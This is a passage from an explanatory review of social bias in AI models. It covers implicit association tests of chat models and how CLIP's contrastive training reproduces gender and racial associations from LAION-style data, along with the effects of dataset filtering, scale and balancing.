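| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models but had almost no effect on the other two. The result for Claude is more convincing because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas for OpenAI they had to compare two different models.

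Apsel and Jones then tested whether reasoning weakens learned associations in general. They used words such as "cause" and "restore", which people rate as neutral but which often appear in negative or positive contexts. "Cause", for example, often comes before words like "damage" or "illness". Reasoning didn't reduce these associations in any model, so it seems to act specifically on social stereotypes, perhaps because the model recognises them and applies values it learned in later training. The differences between topics fit this explanation. Reasoning had the most effect on the association between race and guilt, a well-known stereotype, and the least on skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many other meanings. Apsel and Jones caution that a lower score may mean only that the model does better on this task.

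Two further tests of recent models seem to contradict each other. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) asks questions about people whose social group is either named or only implied by their characteristics. Three closed models, including GPT-5-mini, showed almost no bias in either version. When the question lacked the information needed to answer it, all eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were more biased if the group was implied than if it was named. The median difference in bias score was 0.25.

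*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), by contrast, found the strongest associations in large closed models. It gave seven models a word association test with standard Dutch words, words from Straattaal (a Dutch street language), and two sets of names, one common among people with a migration background and one among people without. All seven models tended to match Straattaal with the first set of names. The tendency was strongest in GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only slight in Qwen3-30B.

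The difference probably comes from the answers each test allows. In *ImplicitBBQ* a model can reply that the information is insufficient, while the word association test makes it pick a name for every word. The Dutch result may also partly reflect what the models learned about who speaks Straattaal. Scores rose when the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic groups, and the larger models scored close to the maximum of 1. If the models had identified the task as a test of prejudice, naming the groups should have lowered their scores.

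### Whether the tests predict behaviour

Psychologists have long disagreed about what the Implicit Association Test measures in people. Apsel and Jones note that its results correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report. Some researchers now think it reflects patterns in a person's surroundings, such as which words often occur together, more than the person's private prejudice. Word embeddings fit this interpretation well because they learn only from such patterns.

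The versions for chat models also differ from the human test in that they don't use reaction times. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which gave 24 models an association test about selfishness and altruism, advises reading the scores as explicit associations between meanings, not as unconscious attitudes. Bai and colleagues likewise make no claim about conscious or unconscious states, and use "implicit" only to describe the indirect method of measurement.

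The practical dispute is whether a high score predicts biased behaviour. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, described in the first section, found no such link for word embeddings. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports a similar failure for questionnaires on sexism and racism that psychologists developed for people. The models' scores correlated weakly or even negatively with their behaviour, and changed when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options.

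*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that questionnaires may be the wrong instrument for language models and that indirect tests can do better. It cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which scores on an adapted association test of neutral words correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model later wrote. This result supports indirect tests in general, but the words were not about social groups, and the sentiment of a text is much closer to what the test measures than a hiring decision would be.

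Bai and colleagues provide more direct evidence on social bias. For GPT-4, a one-point increase in the word association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, enough to raise the rate of such decisions from 50% to about 73%. However, GPT-4 completed the association test and then made the decision within a single prompt, so its word pairings may have influenced the decision. The decisions also used the same kinds of words as the association test, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may limit how far the result applies to real decisions.

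Embeddings predicted GPT-4's decisions less well than its own word pairings did. The researchers had no access to GPT-4's internal vectors, so they used two separate OpenAI embedding models. Scores from these models correlated with the word association scores at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging by stereotype. In Llama3-Chat-8B, an open model, the two measures agreed on average but not for individual prompts. Embeddings therefore seem more useful for identifying which stereotypes a model has learned than for predicting a particular answer.

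Katô and Miyao's results for word embeddings fit the same pattern: correlations were higher when the association test used words from the application itself. A test predicts a behaviour better when it closely resembles that behaviour, but it then adds less to what direct observation would show. Bai and colleagues recommend association tests as a first check on a model whose future uses can't all be predicted. They add that a score of zero isn't necessarily desirable, because a model without these associations couldn't recognise a stereotype in someone else's writing.

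Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new social biases as they explore different options while making decisions. A test of learned associations carried out beforehand could not detect these biases, even if it measured every association perfectly.

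## How image and caption training produces the same associations

Word2vec learns from which words appear near each other, and CLIP learns from which captions appear with which pictures. The methods are alike enough that CLIP's similarities also approximate PMI, here between a picture and a caption. Researchers can now measure how closely the associations in real models match those in their training data, at least for gender.

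### The contrastive loss

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into embeddings of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of N image-caption pairs. For each caption, the model has to pick out the matching image from all N images in the batch. Training reduces a number called the loss, which for caption yᵢ and its own image xᵢ is

loss = −log [exp(cos(xᵢ, yᵢ) ÷ τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(cos(xₖ, yᵢ) ÷ τ)]

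Here cos is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all N images. The temperature, τ, is a small number that training also adjusts. The fraction in the brackets is the probability the model gives the right image, so the loss is 0 when that probability is 1. CLIP calculates the same loss for every image, with the captions as candidates, and averages the results.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the caption "a nurse at work" has a similarity of 0.30 with its own picture and of 0.28 and 0.25 with the other two. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.01 gives 30, 28 and 25. The correct picture then gets a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. With a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give it a probability of only 34%, because a higher temperature reduces the effect of small differences in similarity.

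Training lowers the loss by raising the first similarity and lowering the other two. It pushes hardest against wrong pictures that already seem to match the caption well, here about twenty times as hard against the second picture as against the third. The second picture might show another nurse, but the loss treats every pairing except the original one as wrong. Over many batches, training also matches such a picture with its own caption, which pulls it back towards the word "nurse". The similarity between a kind of picture and a kind of caption therefore reflects how often they belong together, balanced against how often they appear in the same batch by chance.

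Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it with batches of 32,768 image and caption pairs and kept the temperature from falling below 0.01.

### From the loss to PMI

To see where this balance lies, imagine a guesser who knows exactly how often every picture goes with every caption. The guesser sees a caption y and N pictures, one of which is the match while the others are random. The probability that picture x is the match is proportional to P(x | y) ÷ P(x), which compares how likely the picture is with this caption and how likely it is in general. No model can do better on average, so the loss is lowest when CLIP gives the same probabilities as the guesser. This requires

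cos(x, y) ÷ τ = log [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] + constant

Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the PMI formula from the previous section, with a picture and a caption in place of two words. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states this result for CLIP's two-way loss. The constant cancels when a test compares how similar two pictures are to the same word. With a one-way loss, the extra term might not cancel, because contrastive training can leave an offset that depends on one of the two items, as *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) notes. The offset could then make pictures of women and men differ in their similarity to "nurse" even if the training data associated both equally with the word.

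Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, extend the result to SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that is trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as matching or not. They also applied the formula, using one CLIP model's similarities to prompts such as "A photo of pets" to weight each picture when training another. At comparable stages of training, the second model recognised pet breeds 2–8 percentage points more accurately than a model trained without the weights. The similarities therefore carry usable information about these ratios, although the experiment doesn't show how precise that information is.

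Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons why real models fall short of the ideal: training may not find the best solution, and a single embedding per picture or caption may be unable to represent every pattern of PMI. A third reason is that most web captions are close to unique, so a model can't learn a separate value for each one and has to generalise from captions with similar words, much as word2vec generalises from shared neighbours.

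*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) provides some evidence that PMI nevertheless affects real models. It calculated PMI for pairs of common words in LAION-400M captions and found that CLIP was less accurate on pictures that combined things with a low PMI, even though PMI corrects for how common each thing is on its own.

### Why small gaps matter

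Suppose that women make up 80% of the people in pictures captioned "nurse" but 45% of the people in all pictures. The ratio of the first share to the second is 0.80 ÷ 0.45, or 1.78, for women and 0.20 ÷ 0.55, or 0.36, for men. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.58 and −1.01, a gap of about 1.6. At a temperature of 0.01, that is a gap of only 0.016 in cosine similarity. For simplicity, the calculation treats all pictures of women as equally typical of nurses, and does the same for pictures of men.

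If the model had to match "nurse" to one of two pictures whose similarities to the word differed by only 0.016, on a scale from −1 to 1, it would give the picture of the woman a probability of 83%. Raw similarities are therefore a poor guide to how strong a bias is unless the temperature is also known.

The loss uses each gender's share of the whole dataset as its baseline. In the example, if women made up 45% of the pictures captioned "nurse", the gap would be zero, although most of those pictures would show men. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the surplus of men in LAION-400M explains why CLIP models treat men as the default gender. In the ideal solution, however, a general surplus of men cancels out, so a word such as "person" would lean male only if men's share of its pictures were higher than their share of the whole dataset.

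A generator instead learns to produce the pictures that go with a prompt. If it matched these data perfectly, 80% of the nurses it drew would be women, and a general surplus of men in the data would also appear in its pictures.

### Testing the link between data and models

Girrbach and colleagues used their gender labels to directly compare the training data with the models. For each of 2,261 social categories from Guilbeault and colleagues' list, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", they collected the LAION-400M captions containing the word. They kept the captions whose pictures showed only women or only men, and calculated the share whose pictures showed women. They then measured, in standard deviations, how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men in a CLIP model trained on the same dataset.

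The two measurements were strongly correlated. R², the fraction of the variation between categories that a straight line accounts for, was 0.71 when the pictures used to test CLIP came from LAION-400M. It was 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets, one of photographs and one of artificial faces. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for 356 words from a second list, probably because that list contains many adjectives that also describe things other than people.

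The researchers tested generators by prompting versions 1.1 and 1.4 of Stable Diffusion with phrases such as "A picture of a sailor". They aimed for 100 pictures per category that showed exactly one person with a clear gender, and generated up to 500 to get them. The share of women in the data predicted the share in the generated pictures with an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4.

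The result for generators is less direct. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so LAION-400M is only a proxy for their actual training data. OpenAI also trained their text encoder on a different dataset. The fit is still about as good as for CLIP, which suggests that large web datasets contain much the same gender associations.

### What the fit leaves open

Girrbach and colleagues say that co-occurrence predicts 60–70% of gender bias in these models. This figure is an R², which measures how closely the models' bias follows a straight-line fit to co-occurrence in the data. It doesn't mean that the data cause 60–70% of the bias and the models add the rest. Suppose the data show women in 30%, 50% and 70% of the pictures for three occupations, and a generator draws them in 10%, 50% and 90%. The generator has doubled every departure from an even split, yet a straight line fits perfectly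 and R² is 1. R² would also be 1 for a model that made every category more male by the same amount.

The unexplained 30–40% is equally hard to interpret. Part of it is probably noise, since some categories have little more than 100 captions and their shares could be off by ten points. With the same model and data, R² changed by up to 0.14 depending on which set of test pictures was used. Indirect links may account for another part. If "receptionist" often appears in captions with a word associated with women, CLIP can learn to associate the job with women even from pictures that show no one. Such links are left to future work.

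The relationship may also be curved. According to the PMI formula, CLIP's association should follow the log odds of seeing a woman, which change faster near 0% and 100% than near 50%. The researchers found signs of a curve, but allowing for it raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

The data very plausibly caused the associations, because the loss rewards the model for learning these co-occurrences, but a correlation across categories doesn't prove it. Girrbach and colleagues didn't run the decisive experiment, which would be to change the share of women in the pictures for some categories, retrain CLIP from scratch and check whether its associations moved by the expected amount.

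The same comparison for race was inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared often enough with people who aren't White. The evidence that CLIP's racial associations come from its data is therefore weaker than the evidence for gender. Balanced training data might make such a test possible.

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, listed 374 words covering ten types of bias and used CLIP to find the closest faces to each word in a demographically balanced collection. "Homemaker" was associated with Indian women and "CEO" with White men. For the examples they examined, they found the same stereotypes in a dataset used to train CLIP models. But they inferred gender from the pronouns in captions, so this check provides little evidence about the racial part of the associations. Because they checked only selected examples,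 we also can't tell how many stereotypes in the data the model didn't learn.

### Models trained on images alone

A model can learn these associations without captions. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) adapted the association test to pictures, using photographs of offices and homes, for example, in place of words for career and family. It tested two models trained without labels on ImageNet's 1.2 million web pictures. iGPT learned to predict the next pixel in a small picture. SimCLRv2 used a contrastive loss like CLIP's, but instead of matching a picture with its caption, it learned to match two altered versions of the same picture, such as cropped or blurred copies.

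| Groups and attributes | d for iGPT | d for SimCLRv2 | Pictures per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.34 | 1.69* | 35 |
| Men and women, career and family | 0.62* | 0.74* | 40 |
| Men and women, science and liberal arts | 0.44* | −0.10 | 40 |
| White and Black people, tools and weapons | 0.86 | 1.38* | 6 |
| White and Black people, pleasant and unpleasant | −0.62 | −0.57 | 6 |
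| Lighter and darker skin, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.26* | −0.19 | 7 |

Positive values match the association found in people, and asterisks mark p-values below 0.05. Both models associate men with careers, and this result rests on a reasonable number of pictures. Steed and Caliskan attribute it to which people and settings appear together in pictures, since an earlier study of a similar dataset found women more often in homes and hotels and men more often on industrial sites.

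The racial results are much less stable. With six pictures per group, the pleasantness test gave a result opposite to human bias, but it was not significant. When the researchers collected 40 new pictures per group, iGPT associated White people with pleasantness, with an effect size (d) of 1.16. The test can therefore depend heavily on a handful of photographs, and the first result is not evidence that the model lacked the bias.

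A more fundamental problem is that such tests can find many "biases" even in an untrained network. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning visual models* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) found this when it ran 39 tests on 11 models that shared a design and a training set but had different training tasks, and, for comparison, on a network with random weights.

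The researchers suspected that simple features of the test pictures could explain some of these results. For 13 results, they shuffled the pixels of the pictures for the two groups, which destroys everything except the overall distribution of brightness and colour. Eleven of the 13 biases remained. Pictures chosen to represent pleasant things tend to be brighter than those chosen for unpleasant things, and pictures of light skin are brighter than pictures of dark skin. A test can therefore show a link between light skin and pleasantness even if the model has learned nothing about people.

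This casts doubt on the skin-tone result for iGPT and, to a lesser extent, on other image-only tests of race. It casts less doubt on the career test, because there is no obvious reason for images of men to match images of offices in brightness. Testing an untrained network as a control takes little compute, and without that control it is hard to tell how much of an image association a model learned from its data.

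Sirotkin and colleagues also found differences between models that the test pictures can't explain, since every model was tested on the same ones. At a p-value below 0.01, models with a contrastive loss, the type CLIP uses, showed the most biases, with 8 to 12 each. A model trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated showed none, and one trained by grouping similar pictures showed two. The researchers suggest that a contrastive loss strengthens accidental similarities between pictures. The pattern has exceptions, and the difference between the contrastive models and the others was only just significant (p = 0.045). Still, the results suggest that the training task helps determine which patterns in the data become associations.

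### Race in tests of CLIP

Because CLIP places words and pictures in the same space, researchers can compare a face directly with a written label. Girrbach and colleagues review several such studies by Robert Wolfe, Aylin Caliskan and others. For one of them, *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (2022), researchers blended portraits of White people with portraits of Asian, Black or Latino people in 21 steps. CLIP's associations largely followed hypodescent, the social rule of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the minority group. For example, 89.1% of the female faces halfway between Asian and White were closer to the label "Asian" than to "White".

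The same study found that pictures more similar to the label "White" also tended to be more similar to "person", with a correlation of up to 0.82. A companion study on a larger set of faces found that White, male and middle-aged people were the most likely to match "a photo of a person" better than any label that named a group. A plausible explanation is that people who write captions mention race mainly when the person isn't White. "White" would then be a weak match even for White faces, especially since the word often describes a shirt or a wall in captions.

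A third study tested words for belonging, such as "we" and "our", and found them closer to pictures of White people than to pictures of other groups. The association also affected a system that used CLIP to answer questions about pictures. The system identified 97% of White people as American but only 3% of Asian people, although all the portraits came from the same American database.

In 2021, OpenAI's own researchers had CLIP sort 10,000 faces into categories that included crime-related and non-human labels. CLIP put Black people into the non-human categories more often than any other group, and it gave crime-related labels to men more often than to women. Adding the label "child" greatly reduced these errors for young people. The embeddings were the same with and without that label, so the harm depended partly on which labels the user offered.

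Later studies support the general finding but show more variation. Ghate and colleagues point out that the early work on race covered only three CLIP models. They compared 131 models and found that associations with social groups depend heavily on whether pictures or words represent the group. The same model may therefore show a different amount of racial bias when a test uses names than when it uses faces.

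To control for differences between photographs, Hausladen and colleagues (2024) used artificial faces in which race, gender, age, expression, lighting and pose varied independently. CLIP's judgments still differed by race and gender, and were particularly extreme for Black women. But changing a face's expression could affect a judgment more than changing its age. If one racial group smiles more in a set of test photographs, the effect of smiling can therefore look like an effect of race. This is less of a problem for the blended portraits than for everyday photographs, because the original portraits were taken under standard conditions.

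In 2024, Wolfe and colleagues tested 43 CLIP models on over 1,000 faces that people had rated on 34 attributes. The models had learned human first impressions, even of traits that a picture cannot show, such as trustworthiness. The models reproduced an impression more closely when people agreed more about it. This is consistent with the impressions coming from captions, since only widely shared judgments would leave a consistent pattern in the data.

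### The sexualisation of women

Steed and Caliskan found early evidence of this bias in iGPT, a model trained only on images. They gave it ten artificial portraits, five of women and five of men, cropped below the neck, and had it complete each one eight times. It added a bikini or low-cut top in 52.5% of the completions for women. For men, 7.5% of the completions showed them shirtless or in a low-cut top, and 42.5% showed them in a suit or other work clothes. With only five faces per gender, the percentages are rough, but the difference is too large for a few unusual completions to explain.

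In 2023, Wolfe and colleagues tested nine CLIP models on photographs of partly and fully clothed women that psychologists use to study objectification. The models associated the partly clothed women less strongly with descriptions that mentioned an emotion. Maps of the parts of each picture that mattered most to the model showed a shift from the face to the chest. The effect wasn't limited to revealing clothes, since pictures of professional women were also closer to sexual descriptions than pictures of men in the same professions were. Image generators that used CLIP's text encoder produced sexualised pictures of teenage girls even when the prompt didn't call for them.

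Web captions are a plausible source of the association between women and sexual descriptions, since Díaz and colleagues found sexual topics prominent in LAION-400M captions that name sexual identities. Their audit started from identity terms rather than pictures of women, so the link to the data is less well established than for occupations and social roles. Broader comparisons of models may miss this association. Ghate and colleagues measured only whether groups were closer to pleasant or unpleasant things, and studies have found that people tend to associate pleasantness more with women than with men. A model can score as favourable to women on such a test and still associate them with sexual descriptions.

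## What dataset choice, filtering and size change

If a model's associations come from its training data, developers should be able to change them by choosing, filtering or balancing that data. Researchers can test this with OpenCLIP, a public collection of CLIP models trained on different datasets.

### A comparison of 131 models

Ghate and colleagues ran 26 association tests on each of 131 CLIP models, which produced the 3,406 results mentioned in the first section. The models were trained on 26 datasets, use 55 network designs, and have between 102 million and 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each test measures which of two groups the model places closer to pleasant words or pictures. The pairs are flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, women and men, European Americans and African Americans, and young and old people.

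Models trained on different data often differ in size and design too, so comparing simple averages would be misleading. The researchers instead used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates how much the effect size d changes with one factor when the others stay the same. It also includes a separate baseline for each type of test and allows the effects of model size and dataset size to vary between types. The separate baselines matter because the average d is 1.34 for flowers and insects but only 0.36 for gender and 0.25 for race.

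Only the choice of dataset made a clear difference. The table shows how much higher d was for models trained on other datasets than for models trained on CC12M, the baseline.

| Training data | Increase in d over CC12M | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
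| OpenAI's CLIP dataset | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |

No family of network designs differed significantly from the reference design at p < 0.01, and the number of parameters had almost no effect (0.010).

CC12M is an unusual baseline because its captions have a marker for "person" in place of people's names, and several of the tests use names to represent groups. Models trained on CC12M had little chance to learn associations with those names, which may explain part of the gap between CC12M and every other dataset. Ghate and colleagues suggest replacing names as a possible remedy but haven't tested it separately.

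A data filtering network (DFN) is a neural network that selects image-caption pairs. Its developers applied it to CommonPool, which contains 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering by neural networks tends to increase bias more than simpler methods do. The evidence for this is weak. DataComp was also filtered from CommonPool, partly with the neural network CLIP, but its coefficient is slightly lower than CommonPool's. The confidence intervals for DFN and CommonPool also overlap.

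The regression also estimates a single effect per dataset across all 26 tests, eight of which concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. Part of DFN's 0.608 could therefore come from its models associating flowers more strongly with pleasantness, which is not a social bias.

Comparing d with performance makes this more plausible. Models that performed better on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks had a higher d in the tests without people, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.82. For race, the correlation was significant only when pictures represented both the groups and the attributes (0.35).

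For gender, the correlation between model performance and d was negative: −0.51 when the test compared pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, and −0.27 when it used words alone. A positive d means that a model associates women more closely than men with pleasant things, so better models tended to be less favourable to women relative to men. Ghate and colleagues see this as a shift towards men that could reinforce stereotypes. But the average d was positive in both settings, so for many models the shift may have reduced the gap between women and men.

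### Filtering by image-text similarity

Much of the text attached to web images doesn't describe them. To remove mismatched pairs, dataset creators often use an existing CLIP model to calculate the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, and keep only pairs above a threshold. The threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp's creators kept the top 30% of pairs, which meant a threshold of 0.243 with one of OpenAI's larger CLIP models. Other filters score images for beauty instead of similarity to their captions.

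A similarity filter can pass on the associations of the model that computes its scores. In the nurse example from the previous section, pictures of women scored 0.016 higher in similarity to the word "nurse" than pictures of men. Suppose two equally accurate image-caption pairs score 0.250 for a female nurse and 0.234 for a male nurse. A threshold of 0.243 keeps the first and discards the second, so the next model trains on a smaller proportion of male nurses than the web contains.

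*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool. In a sample of 100,000 images, Amazon's face-analysis software found about 11,000 with exactly one face. It labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Men's share rose from about 59% to 62% because their pictures passed the filter 3.8 percentage points more often.

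Among children and teenagers, girls were more common than boys and passed the filter more often, while the reverse was true of older adults. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that the filter removes a larger share of groups that were already rarer.

The results for race fit that pattern less neatly. The researchers grouped the faces by how similar their CLIP embeddings were to those of portraits of people who had stated their race. Faces grouped as Asian passed the filter least often, followed by White, Latino and Black faces. White faces made up 66.8% of the sample before filtering and were still the majority afterwards, even though Latino and Black faces passed more often. Because CLIP was used for both the grouping and the filtering, these results are less secure than those for gender.

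Captions showed larger differences. Those with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than those with other identity terms. English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% for all pairs, as expected of a filter trained on English. Captions with "career" or "technology" passed more often when they also mentioned men, and captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they also mentioned women.

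This is what one would expect if the filter favored stereotypes, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that pass rates may also differ because captions are less accurate on websites with pictures of one group. In that case, the filter would be correctly removing inaccurate captions. To distinguish between these explanations, people would have to judge whether the discarded captions were accurate.

Given the audit's findings, some of the skew in the LAION-400M counts may come from OpenAI's earlier CLIP model and not directly from the web, because the images in which Girrbach and colleagues labelled people had already passed a CLIP filter.

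*DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, reports uneven errors in models trained on filtered data. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the models misclassified 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as women. The developers had blurred the faces in the training images, which may have contributed to the errors.

### Whether larger datasets increase bias

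Researchers disagree about the effect of dataset size. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) compared gender bias in nine CLIP models and found that those pretrained on larger datasets tended to be less biased. The comparison covered only a few datasets and network designs.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, found the opposite for race. They compared two ViT-L/14 models, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. Each model matched 597 studio portraits to one of eight labels: "human being", four non-human labels such as "animal", and "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14% with LAION-400M to 77.4% with the larger LAION-2B, and the share of Black women rose from 21.2% to 41.3%.

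In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 14 models. Models trained on the larger dataset assigned non-human labels less often. The larger ViT-L models also assigned the "criminal" label more often, while the smaller ViT-B models assigned it less often. The table combines figures from both studies.

| Model and group | Labelled "criminal", LAION-400M | Labelled "criminal", LAION-2B |
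|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, Black men | 14% | 77% |
| ViT-B/32, Black men | 99% | 80% |
| ViT-B/16, Black men | 89% | 49% |
| ViT-B/16, White men | 63% | 27% |

ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/32 labelled Black men "criminal" about equally often when trained on LAION-2B. Their rates had started far apart, so one rose and the other fell. Such large swings suggest that the test is very sensitive to details of the model, and we can't infer a general effect of scale from two models.

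For ViT-B/16, whether the disparity between Black and White men shrank or grew depends on the measure. The gap in how often they got the label narrowed from 26 to 23 percentage points, but Black men went from 1.4 to 1.8 times as likely as White men to get it.

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) uses a relative measure of this kind. If a model gives a crime label to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the skew is 0.5, because the first rate is 50% higher. The paper compares OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models in two sizes, on FairFace and on PATA, a set of photographs that includes the surroundings. Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M increased racial skew in crime labels in three of four comparisons, and gender skew in three of four. For the large model on FairFace, racial skew rose from 2.76 to 4.02. But that model gave only 3% of all faces a crime label, so the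 ratios depend on relatively few pictures.

Al Sahili and colleagues also conclude that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's reduces gender skew and increases racial skew. Their figures for crime labels don't support this. For the large models on FairFace, gender skew rose from 0.23 with OpenAI's data to 2.18 with LAION-400M, while racial skew fell from 5.28 to 2.76. On PATA, both were higher with LAION. The source of the data matters, but whether it raises or lowers skew varies with the model and the test pictures.

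Studies that compare LAION-400M with LAION-2B also can't isolate the effect of size, because the larger dataset had a looser similarity threshold. Birhane and colleagues found in 2023 that a hate-speech classifier flagged about 0.30% of captions in LAION-400M and 0.34% in LAION-2B. The extra captions may therefore have been hateful more often, though such a small change probably can't explain a fivefold rise in "criminal" labels. In the test that found this rise, seven of the eight available labels were offensive, whereas the models in Al Sahili and colleagues' test gave crime labels to at most 13% of faces.

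The effect of dataset size is easier to isolate when all the training data comes from one source. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with WebLI, a Google dataset. Training on more examples strengthened the association between gender and occupations but had little effect on the models' general preference for "man" over "woman". Similarly, Ghate and colleagues' regression shows a small increase in d for larger datasets (0.062, p = 0.037), though they call it non-significant because it misses their threshold of 0.01.

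Models trained on larger datasets also seem to learn subtler human judgments. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that dataset size predicts how closely the structure of a model's first impressions of faces resembles the structure of people's.

Studies that measure errors reach a more favourable conclusion. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models. In its only test with people, the models classified celebrities by whether they had blond hair. The score is the accuracy for the worst-recognised group, typically blond men, because blond hair is associated with women. Models trained on larger datasets tended to have higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.57), as did larger models (0.48). But when two models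 differed only in size, the larger one did worse in 16 of 26 cases.

Part of the correlation with dataset size comes from very weak models. Models trained on the 13-million-pair version of CommonPool scored 44% on this test, but their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, was only 4%. The average score fell slightly between LAION-400M and LAION-2B, from 79% to 76%.

Sarridis and colleagues report that carefully selected data improved the worst group's accuracy by up to 25 points, but that figure comes from a test with pictures of cars. For hair colour, models trained on the larger DFN dataset had the highest average, at 86%. Models trained on the smaller DFN dataset averaged 73%, below the 78% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size.

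DFN can therefore do well on this test and still have the highest coefficient in Ghate and colleagues' regression. A model that recognizes images more accurately makes fewer mistakes about blond men, but can also learn more precisely which groups the captions describe in pleasant terms. Most of the evidence suggests that more data from the same kind of source reduces errors without weakening stereotypes, and may strengthen them.

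### Balancing the data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 models to test the effects of balancing data before training. Their algorithm gives each image-caption pair a probability of being kept, chosen so that women and men appear equally often and neither gender is linked to any listed occupation. This removed about 10% of the pairs.

Balancing occupations alone may leave indirect links between gender and occupation. Even if half of the pilots are women, pilots are often pictured in cockpits, which look like machines, and machines may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers therefore made a second version that also separated gender from such proxies, including "computer" and "briefcase".

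One test of a model's default gender had it choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which give no reason to prefer either. Balancing the data reduced the preference for one gender, and including the proxies reduced it further. Balancing also reduced the association between gender and occupations, but here including the proxies made the result worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy all the constraints at once.

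The order of the training data also affected the two biases differently. When the researchers switched between original and balanced data during training, the model's default gender depended mainly on the most recent data, even if that covered only the final 10% of training. Its associations with occupations changed gradually with the total share of balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A short period of further training can therefore correct the default without removing the stereotypes. Reward models that start from CLIP might keep many of its associations for the same reason, although their further training uses different data and a different objective.

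In a larger experiment, the researchers trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, one with balancing (including proxies) and one without. Each model had to choose which of two people, a man and a woman, had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, balancing reduced the gap between the two genders' chances of being chosen from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace, or from about 69% against 31% to 65% against 35%. On two other image sets, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points and from 28.4 to 20.5.

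This comes close to the experiment that Girrbach and colleagues didn't run, and it is good evidence that the data cause part of the bias. But the gap shrank by only 12–28%. Some of the remainder may come from mistakes in the gender and occupation labels, or from links that the list of proxies missed. The figure also describes only the worst occupation, and the version with proxies was the less effective one against this kind of bias. The 12–28% can't be compared with Girrbach and colleagues' 60–70%, which is an R².

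Balancing the data didn't make the models worse at telling men from women. It improved image classification in the smaller CLIP models but made them worse at matching pictures with captions, because it removed many pictures of people. In the SigLIP experiment, which used data that had passed a similarity filter, both abilities improved slightly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues still consider balancing insufficient on its own and recommend combining it with corrections during or after training.

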